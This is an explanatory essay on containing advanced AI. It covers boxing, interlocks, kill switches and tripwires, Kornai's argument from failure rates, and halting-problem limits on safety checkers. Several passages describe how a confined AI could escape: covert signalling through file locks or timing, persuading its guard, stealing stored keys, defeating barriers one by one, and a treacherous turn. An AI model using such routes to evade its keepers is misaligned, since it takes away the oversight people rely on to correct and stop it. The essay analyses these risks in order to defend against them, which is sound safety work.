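# Physical containment, kill switches and mathematical guarantees for advanced AI

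## Containment, interlocks and kill switches: what the terms mean

AI containment means limiting what an artificial intelligence system can affect by restricting its channels to the outside world, such as its network connections, the machines it can operate and the people it can talk to. Computer security has long had methods for isolating untrusted programs, but AI differs because the program may one day be smarter than the people containing it. Most of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can reason and pursue goals at least as well as a person, and superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect smarter than the best human minds in practically every field.

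Some researchers think that good barriers can hold such a system, at least long enough to get useful work out of it. The mathematical linguist András Kornai argued in *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014) that no lock or switch will ever be reliable enough, and that only a mathematical proof could guarantee that the system poses no threat to humanity's existence. Others doubt that anyone could produce such a proof.

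### Walls, door switches and red buttons

An oil depot usually has a low wall around each tank to hold the contents if the tank leaks. The wall works whether the tank rusts through, a valve sticks or a lorry hits the tank. Likewise, the barrier containing an AI system should hold regardless of the system's goals.

An interlock is a device that blocks a dangerous action unless a safety condition is met. In a microwave oven, for example, an interlock cuts power to the part that generates the microwaves whenever the door is open. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes similar interlocks for equipment that an AI system could misuse. A DNA synthesis machine, for instance, would not run without a proof that the job is safe.

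A kill switch is a control that lets people stop a running system at once, such as the red button at the foot of an escalator. Unlike an interlock, it depends on somebody noticing a problem and reaching the switch in time.

All of these safeguards can fail. A failure rate, the probability that a safeguard fails, means little without a unit, such as per use or per operation. One failure per billion openings would be excellent for an oven door, but a processor that carries out a billion operations a second would fail about once a second if it failed once per billion operations.

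### What a system can do and what it wants

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the field its standard way of classifying safeguards. Its "control problem" is a version of an old problem in economics, how to get an agent, such as a manager, to act in the interests of the person who hired them, except that the agent is a machine. Bostrom divides the possible solutions into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. He argues that either kind must be in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be too late to impose anything.

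Boxing, the most familiar form of capability control, can be physical or informational. According to a summary of Bostrom's chapter published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, removing robot arms is not enough for a physical box. A computer can produce radio waves by moving electrons inside its own processor, so the builders would also need a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio. An informational box restricts messages, in the extreme case to typed questions and "yes" or "no" answers. Bostrom also considers stunting, which means running the system on slow hardware or poor data. These limits must be severe enough that the system can't work around them, but not so severe that it becomes ordinary software.

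Tripwires are closer to an automatic kill switch. Detectors monitor for attempts to breach the box, unexpected abilities, or suspicious changes in the system's internal processing, and any of these shuts the project down. Bostrom thought tripwires useful in combination with other methods, but he worried, among other things, that developers whose work is repeatedly halted might start to make the tripwires less sensitive.

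*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) lists four methods of motivation selection from the book. Designers can write ethical rules directly into the system, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. They can teach it to stay within narrow constraints. They can give it a procedure for choosing better moral rules than they could write themselves, or they can add AI to something already benign, such as a human brain. If designers write the goal down, a system may satisfy the wording in a way nobody wanted. Told to maximise happiness, it might find it more efficient to destroy all life and run fast computer simulations of happy thoughts.

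Bostrom also does not expect intelligence alone to lead to good motives. In his orthogonality thesis, he claims that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

The categories overlap a little. Bostrom classifies incentives as capability control, including a scheme in which the system wants secret strings of digits that its keepers hand over one at a time and can destroy if it misbehaves. That scheme works through what the system wants, and the IEET summary objects to the classification for roughly this reason. Containment, interlocks and kill switches fit more clearly under capability control, because none of them is meant to rely on the system's goodwill.

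### From Turing to Kornai

Alan Turing discussed the control of thinking machines in two talks in 1951. In one he imagined people keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and added that even then the human species should feel humbled. In the other he said that such machines would soon outstrip human powers and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control", a line that Tegmark and Omohundro quote at the start of their introduction. Historians disagree about how much Turing was joking.

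The technical work began with a more modest problem. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973), then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, asked how a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data, perhaps one the customer cannot inspect, can be sure that it will not pass the data to the program's owner. The program could write the data to a file or, less obviously, encode a few bits in the bill for its services, or vary its workload so that another program could read the message from changes in the computer's speed.

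In one of his examples, a confined program leaks data through an interlock. As a sensible precaution, many systems stopped programs from opening a file for reading and writing at the same time. The confined program can hold a shared file open to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0. Its partner tries to open the same file and reads an error as 1 and success as 0. Two more files serve as clocks, showing each program when the other has sent or received a bit, so the pair can transmit any amount of data.

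Lampson did have a rule that was sufficient for confinement, which was that a program must not call any other program, including the operating system. He called it "quite impractical" because a program so isolated can hardly do anything. For useful programs, he proposed finding and blocking every channel through which they could leak, but conceded that there was probably no rigorous way to find them all. A customer who could tolerate some leakage had the easier option of limiting how much could escape.

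From about 2010 to 2014, writers on AI took up the same problem for a more capable program. An "oracle" AI, a name that LessWrong's *Oracle AI* page credits to Bostrom, would do nothing except answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom analysed ways of controlling one in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and found that even this narrow design posed considerable difficulties. In Lampson's terms, the answers are a legitimate channel, like the bill, and closing that channel would make the oracle useless.

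Containment also depends on the person reading the AI's answers, because the AI might persuade them to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tested this in 2002 by playing a boxed AI in a typed conversation, and he persuaded the human guard to release it. A role-play between two people is weak evidence about machines, but it shows that a guard with every reason to refuse can still be persuaded. In 2012 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested that an oracle should give only yes-or-no answers, which leaves less room for persuasion, and that nobody should ever let an AI out of its box.

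Kornai's paper followed in 2014 and abandoned physical containment. Kornai set a tolerable failure rate of one error in 10⁶⁴ logic operations, far lower than physical engineering can achieve, and concluded that the guarantee had to come from mathematics.

### Passing tests, a statistical bound and a proof

Mathematics could reveal failures that testing misses, as the formula n² + n + 41 illustrates. It gives a prime number (one divisible only by itself and 1) for every n from 0 to 39, starting with 41, 43, 47 and 53. After forty primes in a row, a reasonable person might stop checking. But at n = 40 the formula gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. Algebra shows why: 40² + 40 is 40 × 41, and adding another 41 makes 41 × 41.

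Forty passed tests are empirical evidence, and they show only that the formula works in those forty cases. The tests also covered the first forty cases, which are a poor sample.

A statistical bound requires a random sample. For n from 0 to 99, the formula gives 86 primes and 14 failures. Forty tests in counting order found no failures, but twenty values picked at random from that range would include at least one about 95% of the time. More generally, a tester who draws N cases at random and sees no failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/N, so 3,000 trials without a failure support a bound of one in 1,000. The bound applies only to the range the tester drew from, so any number of samples from 0 to 39 would provide no evidence about 40.

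*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) describes a hypothetical case in which people put only 1,000 questions to an advanced AI system. If each question carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of getting through all of them safely is (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The 1 in 10,000 figure is an assumption, however, and somebody would have to establish the rate for a real system. The calculation also assumes that the rate stays the same from one question to the next. That would be false for a system that behaved well until it had a good opportunity to turn against its owners, the moment Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn".

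Now drop the 41 and consider the claim that n² + n is always even. The proof takes two lines:

n² + n = n(n + 1), the product of two neighbouring whole numbers.
One of any two neighbours is even, so their product is even.

The conclusion is a deductive guarantee, meaning that it follows logically from its premises and so holds in every case they cover. Here, without any sampling, it covers every whole number, including those too large for any computer to write down.

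Because n² + n is always even, the first formula, n² + n + 41, always gives an odd number. We can be certain of this without knowing which values of n give primes. Kornai's "method of bounds" similarly settles a question with a crude but certain limit, without making an exact prediction.

A proof establishes only the statement it proves. Proving that a number is odd, for example, does not show that it is prime. For an AI system, the statement to prove is the specification, an exact account of what the system must or must not do. The proof also depends on a trusted base, which is everything it relies on without proving, such as the hardware and the program that checks the proof. If the specification or the trusted base contains a mistake, the system can be dangerous even though the proof is valid.

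### Four positions on what a guarantee is

Much of the disagreement about containment comes from people using "guarantee" for different things.

Kornai holds that physical restraints cannot be made reliable enough and that only deduction can bound an AGI. He uses "guarantee" to mean a theorem that binds any agent able to reason. He hopes for a moral theorem drawn from the work of the philosopher Alan Gewirth, and he presents it as a research programme because the argument still needs a formal proof.

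Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no general guarantee is possible, because no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. Haider agrees in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, taking a guarantee to mean complete control, with full prediction of the system's actions and obedience to safety requirements in every possible scenario. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) goes further, arguing that no one could prove a system safe even if it were. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would be a perfect interlock, in the sense used for ovens and oil tanks. Their result does not show that physical isolation must fail, and they grant that complete isolation is an option, though it would mean losing the machine's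 benefits.

Tegmark and Omohundro believe that barriers can contain even a superintelligence if the barriers are proven correct. Their guarantee is a machine-checked proof that a given piece of software or hardware meets its specification. Bostrom separates limits on what a system can do from control over its goals. Like Kornai, Tegmark and Omohundro trust proof, but they would use much of it to limit what the system can do, while Kornai's theorem would apply to its goals.

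Turchin holds that many independent, imperfect barriers together can be enough to contain an AI of roughly human level. The guarantee here is a probability that depends on certain conditions. He doubts that the same barriers would contain a superintelligence, so he wants to use them to prevent one from arising. He also expects any confinement to fail eventually, so he would limit how many times people run the system at full strength.

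## The case that no physical restraint is reliable enough

Kornai argues that physical restraints can't be reliable enough for AGI. He derives the error rate that an AGI would have to meet from the fossil record, and he treats the precision of the best measurements in physics as the limit of what engineers could build. The required error rate is more than fifty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) smaller than that limit.

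### From the fossil record to one error in 10⁶⁴

Designers of radioactive equipment can aim to keep its emissions several orders of magnitude below natural background radiation, so that they add little to the danger people already face. Kornai applies the same rule to extinction. He takes as the background the "big five" mass extinctions of the past half billion years, roughly one every 10⁸ years. One of them, about 444 million years ago, eliminated nearly half of all genera. If the next one killed a billion people, the average would be ten deaths a year, fewer than the 500 or so that he cites for wasps, hornets and bees. He wants the chance that an AGI pushes "the wrong button" to be no higher than this background rate of one in 10⁸ a year.

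He then counts the occasions on which the machine could go wrong. A gigahertz processor performs about 10⁹ operations a second, which he rounds to 10¹⁷ a year. Future processors will be faster, and Kornai sees no defensible limit short of physics itself, so he allows one operation per Planck time, a tiny unit that physicists construct from the fundamental constants. He puts that at no more than 10⁵⁶ logic operations a year. The target follows by multiplication:

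10⁸ years × 10⁵⁶ operations a year = 10⁶⁴ operations.

An AGI that erred once in 10⁶⁴ operations would pose about as much danger as the natural background risk. To make it a thousand times safer, its builders would need to reduce the error rate to one in 10⁶⁷.

Kornai argues that physics falls far short of the precision required. Physicists know the electron's g-factor, which describes its magnetism, to better than one part in 10¹². Richard Feynman compared an earlier result, good to one part in 10¹⁰, to knowing the distance from New York to Los Angeles to within the width of a human hair. Physicists know most constants less precisely, and the gravitational constant to only four digits. Kornai estimates that each new digit takes at least two decades, so getting from 12 digits to 64 would take over a thousand years. Mathematicians, however, have computed trillions of digits of π, and he concludes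 that only mathematics can supply the guarantee.

### Checking the arithmetic

Kornai's figure of 10⁵⁶ is too high by a factor of about 170,000. Swinburne University's *Planck Time* gives the unit as 5.39 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and a year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so one operation per Planck time comes to about 6 × 10⁵⁰ a year. His figure also conflicts with an earlier example in his paper, in which he imagines picking the best 500 books out of 1,000 by trying every possible selection. There are more than 10²⁹⁸ selections, and he says a processor working at the Planck limit would need 10²⁵⁴ seconds to try them all, which implies roughly 10⁵¹ operations a year.

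The correction relaxes the target to one error in about 6 × 10⁵⁸, which hardly makes a physical lock more feasible.

But a computer can perform many operations at once, so one operation per Planck time is not really a ceiling either. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* derives a limit from energy instead. A one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, however the work is divided among its parts. That is about 1.7 × 10⁵⁸ a year, which makes the target stricter than Kornai's, and a heavier computer could do more. For a world with several AGIs, Kornai suggests 10¹²⁰ operations, a figure from Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe*, but that is a total for the history of the universe, and Kornai doesn't convert it to a yearly rate.

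At the other extreme, the table includes machines that people can build, such as Kornai's gigahertz processor and a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. The last column gives the distance from one part in 10¹², Kornai's figure for the best measurement.

| Assumed computer | Operations a year | Tolerable error rate | Gap, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
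| One-kilogram limit (Lloyd) | 1.7 × 10⁵⁸ | one in 2 × 10⁶⁶ | 54 |
| "Planck limit" as printed (Kornai) | 10⁵⁶ | one in 10⁶⁴ | 52 |
| Planck limit, corrected | 6 × 10⁵⁰ | one in 6 × 10⁵⁸ | 47 |
| Cluster of 100,000 chips | 3 × 10²⁷ | one in 3 × 10³⁵ | 23–24 |
| Gigahertz processor | 10¹⁷ | one in 10²⁵ | 13 |

Even on Kornai's own terms, it is hard to maintain that physics can never deliver the precision required for the gigahertz processor. He allows that existing theories may be much more accurate than today's instruments can show, and that physicists might reach 24 or even 36 digits without any new physics. The target is just above 24 digits, so 36 would exceed it. In the 2012 conference version of his paper, Kornai put the best measurements at one part in 10¹⁷, which would narrow the gap to eight orders of magnitude.

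Even with the number corrected, Kornai's argument has a logical problem. In the library example, he underestimates the work and overestimates the computer, and the task is still impossible, so rough bounds are enough to prove his point. With the interlock, he overestimates the number of chances to fail. A device that met the resulting target would certainly be reliable enough, but one that missed it might be too, because the real machine will perform far fewer operations and most of them will have nothing to do with any button. To show that no interlock is reliable enough, he would need a lower limit on the number of dangerous occasions, and he doesn't give one.

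### One chance of disaster per operation

If operations are left out, Kornai's target is one catastrophe in 10⁸ years, which is still strict. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), American aviation guidance sets a maximum probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing. An aircraft that flew all year at exactly that rate would have a yearly risk of about 10⁻⁵, roughly a thousand times what Kornai allows. But engineers do work on shortfalls of three orders of magnitude, which they don't do for shortfalls of fifty.

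An interlock's reliability is most naturally measured in failures per use, since it has to work only when the machine requests the dangerous action. Kornai could reply that an AGI might make requests as fast as it can compute, and that counting operations covers this worst case because each request takes at least one operation. That is a fair point about a password check running on the same hardware as the AGI, for example, but it is much weaker when the keepers control the pace of requests. A lock that accepts one request a minute will face about 5 × 10¹³ requests in 10⁸ years, whether the machine behind it runs at a gigahertz or at the Planck limit.

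Failures also tend to cluster. In an online discussion of the conference version, a reader recalled an old analogy of Yudkowsky's about computer chips. If a tree falls on a house and crushes a laptop, it destroys every transistor in the laptop at once. Averaging such accidents over all transistors gives a failure rate that looks far too high for a chip to work, yet chips work very well when no tree falls on them. The reader wondered whether the conference version's target of one error in 10⁶³ operations missed the same point. It probably does, because one accident may cause a billion errors in an afternoon, and even one error may be enough for a catastrophe if it happens in the wrong place.

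### Precision is not a failure rate

A simpler flaw in the comparison with physical constants is that it confuses how precisely people know a quantity with how often a device fails. Physicists know the gravitational constant to only four digits, but this doesn't mean that gravity fails to pull a dropped hammer down one time in 10,000. The speed of light has no uncertainty in the Particle Data Group's 2025 table of constants, yet radar sets, which rely on it, still break down.

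Digital circuits work because they tolerate imprecision. A circuit that reads any voltage above some threshold as a 1 gives the right answer even if the voltage is off by several per cent. Lloyd points out that conventional computers use billions of electrons to store one bit, and that designers use this redundancy to make them reliable.

Some ordinary safeguards already beat Kornai's number, at least in theory. A lock that opens only for a randomly chosen 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, so a random guess succeeds with a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁷. A machine that made Kornai's full 10⁵⁶ guesses a year for a hundred million years would have about one chance in 10¹³ of opening it. The lock is a physical safeguard, the kind Kornai says cannot work, though he might well reply that its security comes from mathematics, which he doesn't object to. A better reply is that the calculation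 covers only guessing. The key has to be stored somewhere, and a thief might be able to read it there.

Or take sixteen barriers, each of which fails once in 10,000 uses. If they fail independently, the chance that all sixteen fail together is

(10⁻⁴)¹⁶ = 10⁻⁶⁴.

Fairly ordinary engineering can achieve one failure in 10,000 uses, so the low combined failure rate depends almost entirely on the barriers failing independently. If a faulty software update disabled every barrier at once one time in a million, the combined failure rate would be about one in a million, and a seventeenth barrier with the same weakness would not improve it. Real barriers tend to share a power supply, a supplier or a designer, and in experiments, separately written programs have failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

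There is also a version of Kornai's doubt that doesn't confuse precision with reliability. An engineer who claims a failure rate of 10⁻⁶⁴ must have calculated it, since nobody could run enough trials, and the calculation may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

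P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. In one example, that probability is one in a billion. The argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds one in a million to the total risk, a thousand times the reported figure. If the reported figure were 10⁻⁶⁴ instead, the total would still be about one in a million.

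The inputs are made up, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. They also note that hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. Since risk analysts have more time to check their work, they consider one error per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess for analysts.

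This supports Kornai's scepticism about physical devices, but it is also a problem for his alternative. A proof that catastrophe is impossible sets P(X | A) to zero but doesn't reduce the chance that the proof, or its account of the machine, is mistaken. Kornai knows that mathematicians make errors, which is partly why he wants short, simple proofs. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could justify putting the chance of error in a safety claim about a real machine as low as 10⁻⁶⁴, whether the claim came from a laboratory or a theorem. Ord and colleagues suggest reducing the doubt by finding a second, independent argument, because both would then have to be wrong.

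### How small a risk is small enough

One catastrophe per 100 million years is a reasonable estimate of the natural background rate. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) puts the rate of the "big five" mass extinctions at fewer than one per 100 million years. Including 13 lesser mass extinctions raises it to about one per 30 million years.

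A mass extinction would not necessarily kill every human, so they also used our survival so far to estimate the risk of human extinction. The genus *Homo* has lasted about two million years, which would be unlikely if the natural risk of extinction were high. They infer that this risk is probably below one in 870,000 a year, and it could be far smaller. Using this upper limit instead of Kornai's figure would loosen his target about a hundredfold, a small change to a number with 64 zeros.

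The natural background may not be the right standard. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) discussed fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Some people involved in the colliders had considered an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from a large asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent was not persuaded, because nearly everyone alive today will die of natural causes within 120 years, yet nobody would excuse an industry for killing 10,000 unwilling people a year on the grounds that natural causes kill far more.

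Kent started instead from British rules on radioactive waste, under which a risk above 10⁻⁶ a year of killing about five people was unacceptable. Scaling up from five people to the world's population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Including 10¹⁷ possible future lives lowers the limit to about 10⁻²² a year, though Kent admitted that this last step is controversial.

Others have tolerated more risk. Kent recounts a published interview in which Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have called off the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the figure up and that the real danger was far smaller. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell draws on nuclear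 power to argue that if people accept one chance in ten million a year of a meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Kornai's figure is at the lenient end of that range.

Kornai's 10⁻⁸ and Kent's 10⁻²² differ by fourteen orders of magnitude. Replacing a gigahertz processor with one at the corrected Planck limit moves the target by nearly 34 orders of magnitude. So the final number depends much more on the assumed clock speed than on how much anyone values the survival of humanity, which is odd for a safety standard.

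In established industries, regulators usually decide how much risk is acceptable. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 10⁻⁶ as broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI safety frameworks have no adequate answer to the same question, "How safe is safe enough?" For instance, a policy from the AI company xAI, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but describes the probability the company is concerned about only as "non-trivial". Russell has asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, NDTV reports.

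### An opponent who looks for the weak point

Kornai could make a better argument without relying on fossils or Planck times. A failure rate is an average over the situations that happen to come up, so it doesn't account for someone who deliberately tries to cause a failure.

A person who picks n at random from 0 to 99 will find that the formula n² + n + 41 fails to give a prime number 14% of the time. A person who knows some algebra and wants it to fail can pick 40 and succeed every time. If only one value in 10⁶⁴ failed, picking at random would be safe for longer than the universe has existed, but a person who could work out the failing value would still need only one attempt.

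A capable AI system that wanted to escape would look for a weak point in its containment. If it could find and reach one before its keepers did, the barrier's past reliability would not prevent the escape.

Kornai's paper contains parts of this argument, although he doesn't rest his case on them. He wants AGIs to recognise humans as beings with rights, and rejects ordinary friend-or-foe devices for this purpose because an AGI could easily detach or blind them. He also describes how a person could beat a chess program far stronger than any human player by feeding it false moves, tampering with its multiplication routines, or changing a counter in the middle of a search so that it skips a move it has never considered. The program has no defence against these attacks because they fall outside the game of chess. The people confining an AGI may be similarly unprepared for the methods it uses to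 escape. Kornai expects AGIs that strive for agency to work at circumventing other people's attempts to control them.

An AI working against its keepers would try to steal a 256-bit key from where it is stored, or get it from someone who knows it, rather than guess it. Yudkowsky, playing a boxed AI, persuaded the guard to let him out, and the confined program in Lampson's example sent messages through the interlock that controlled access to files.

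The sixteen barriers are also much less useful against an intruder than against accidents. The chance that all of them fail by accident is the product of their individual failure rates. But if an intruder can work on the barriers one at a time, the effort needed to defeat them only adds up. An intruder who needs a week to find the flaw in each barrier will get through all sixteen in sixteen weeks.

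Defenders of containment can reasonably reply that keepers can catch a system while it is trying to escape. If they have an even chance of noticing the attack at each barrier, independently of the others, and always stop an attack they notice, the system gets through all sixteen barriers only once in 65,536 attempts on average. Searching for flaws also takes information and opportunities to experiment, and a well-designed box would restrict both. How well these defenses work depends on how much more capable the system is than its keepers. Keepers can estimate their chance of noticing attacks they have thought of, but a much more capable system might use one they haven't.

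Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building emergency brakes for systems that slip out of human control, but that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

The argument from an intelligent opponent assumes that the barrier has a flaw the system can find. Kornai doesn't show that every barrier must have one. But counting past failures can't rule out flaws in a particular barrier; someone would have to examine the barrier, or the program behind it, and establish that it is safe in every case.

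## The case that no general test can certify a program as safe

It is impossible to write a program that can read the code of any other program and always determine correctly whether running it would harm people. With such a program, the operators of an AI system could check the AI and the software in every barrier around it, and run only what passed. The proof that it cannot exist builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no general method can determine which computations ever finish.

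Nobody disputes the mathematics, but people disagree about what it means for AI, because trusting one program requires far less than a test that works on every program.

### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten stops at zero, while one that counts up from ten with no upper limit runs forever. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and any input and determines correctly, in a finite time, whether the program will stop. Running the program gives an answer only if it stops, because a program that is still going after a year could still stop later.

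*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. Suppose someone has written a procedure, D, that always answers correctly.

1. Use D to write a new program, G. When G receives the code of a program, it asks D whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input.
2. If D answers "it stops", G goes into an endless loop. If D answers "it runs forever", G stops at once.
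3. Now give G its own code. If D predicts that G stops, G loops. If D predicts that G loops, G stops.

D is wrong in both cases, so no such D exists. The question is therefore undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer on every input. Each proposed D fails on a G built specifically for it, but some other procedure may judge that G correctly.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost everything people might want to know about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as accepting exactly one password. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example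 of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting them.

### A harmful program with a puzzle in front

Alfonseca and colleagues, whose paper circulated from about 2016 and appeared in a journal in 2021, applied this reasoning to harm. They suppose that a function called Harm can tell whether any given program will hurt people on any given input. Then they write a program called HaltHarm, which has two steps:

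1. Run program T on input I.
2. Harm humans.

The first step is harmless because T runs in isolation from the outside world. HaltHarm gets to the second step only if T stops, so it hurts people exactly when T stops on I. Anyone who had the function Harm could therefore use it to solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, Harm cannot exist.

Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture says that there is no such number, and nobody has proved or refuted it. The program is short and easy to read, but anyone certifying it as safe would have to prove the conjecture. Testing doesn't help much. Pérez-Acle ran the program on every even number up to about two million without incident, while a similar program based on a false conjecture, that every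 square is below one million, performed the forbidden action at step 1,001.

Forbidden actions are easy to confirm once they happen, but leaks are harder. Suppose a program knows a secret that is either 0 or 1, and it leaks if its published output depends on the secret. If it has published a number in a trial where the secret is 0, but nothing so far in a trial where the secret is 1, it may be leaking, or the second trial may just be slower. Pérez-Acle proves that no checkable set of rules can confirm every leaky program, or every leak-free one. The proof assumes unlimited running time and an observer who ignores timing. Lampson's confined program could send messages by varying its speed, which this definition wouldn't count as a leak.

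To extend the argument from arbitrary programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible operations harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in general. In practice, they add, the machine's keepers would have to accept some error rate, which could be arbitrarily small but never zero.

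They also conclude that people may not know when superintelligence has arrived. Some programs display superintelligence and others don't, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can always tell which are which. This is less troubling than it sounds, because the theorem concerns what a program computes, however long it takes, and speed is surely part of what people mean by intelligence. Whether a program can pass a fixed set of exams within an hour is decidable, since an examiner can run it for an hour and mark the answers.

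### One program is not all programs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a reply within weeks, worried that press coverage was presenting AI safety as mathematically impossible. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that particular programs can be predictable even though no procedure can predict every program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable, just as Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

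The remaining assumption is that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, but people choose what to calculate for reasons, and nobody concludes that they are unpredictable in principle.

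Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated something like this. They accept that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling, but argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change couldn't work under such restrictions. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't support this judgement about what those problems require. Tool-using language models already write programs and submit them for execution, so a system that runs much more than its designers wrote is realistic, but its operators can still decide which of those programs to run.

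It is possible in principle to prove that one particular program is safe, but CSER also concedes that a particular program may be too complicated to predict in practice.

### A checker that rejects what it cannot verify

A perfect test must be right about every program, whereas a cautious test must be right only about the programs it accepts and can wrongly reject safe ones.

Imagine that a program controls a pump that must never run faster than 100 units. The only way to change the speed is an instruction that sets it. A simple checker could accept a program only if every such instruction either names a fixed number no higher than 100 or takes the smaller of some value and 100. Here are its verdicts on four programs:

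| Program | Safe? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Set the speed to the operator's request or 100, whichever is smaller | Yes | Accept |
| Set the speed to 150 | No | Reject |
| Read a whole number n; if n² + n is odd, set the speed to 150 | Yes | Reject |
| Look for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes; if one turns up, set the speed to 150 | Nobody knows | Reject |

The checker always finishes because it reads each instruction only once. It never accepts an unsafe program, because no instruction it allows can push the speed above 100. But it also rejects the third program, which is safe because n² + n is always even. Its designer could add rules about odd and even numbers so that it accepts this program, but it would still reject other safe programs.

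This can't be fixed entirely. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that never accepts an unsafe program must fail to accept infinitely many safe ones, and shows how to write one of them. The program runs the checker on itself, sets the speed to 150 if the checker accepts, and otherwise does nothing. Accepting this program would make it unsafe, so the checker can't accept it. The program therefore does nothing, and the checker has rejected a safe program.

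Engineers already use such checkers. Linux has one for small add-on programs called eBPF programs, and it rejects any program it can't prove safe. How much useful software a cautious checker rejects depends on the checker and on the programs. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small artificial language, and cautious methods classified 98.2% of them as safe or unsafe, with no errors. A cruder rule accepted only models that contained no forbidden action. It accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

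Random programs are also rarely difficult to check. In a sample of 2.2 million, only 1.6% were unsafe, and a test lasting 128 steps caught all of them. But nobody wrote those programs to get past a checker, whereas a capable AI system that wanted to escape would look for a case the test misses.

### Deadlines and finite machines

The halting problem depends on unlimited time. With a deadline, an inspector can always get an answer. For example, an inspector can learn whether a program will do something forbidden within an hour by running it in isolation for an hour and watching.

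Pérez-Acle shows that an inspector that is always right must run for roughly the whole time limit on some programs. This is because a program can run the inspector on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict, provided the verdict comes early enough. Pérez-Acle tested eight inspectors, writing an opponent of this kind for each. The inspector that simulated its opponent for the full time was right at every time limit. The other seven, including one that simulated for half the time and one that tossed a coin, were wrong at every limit.

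Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state they can reach. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Decidable questions can still be infeasible to answer, and they vary widely in difficulty. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), a study of small neural networks that feed their output back in as input, builds on standard results about the question of whether any input makes a program answer "yes" within T steps. If T is written in tally marks, the question is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. If T is written in binary, where thirty digits are enough for a limit of a billion steps, the question is NEXP-complete, which is provably harder. Without a limit, it is undecidable.

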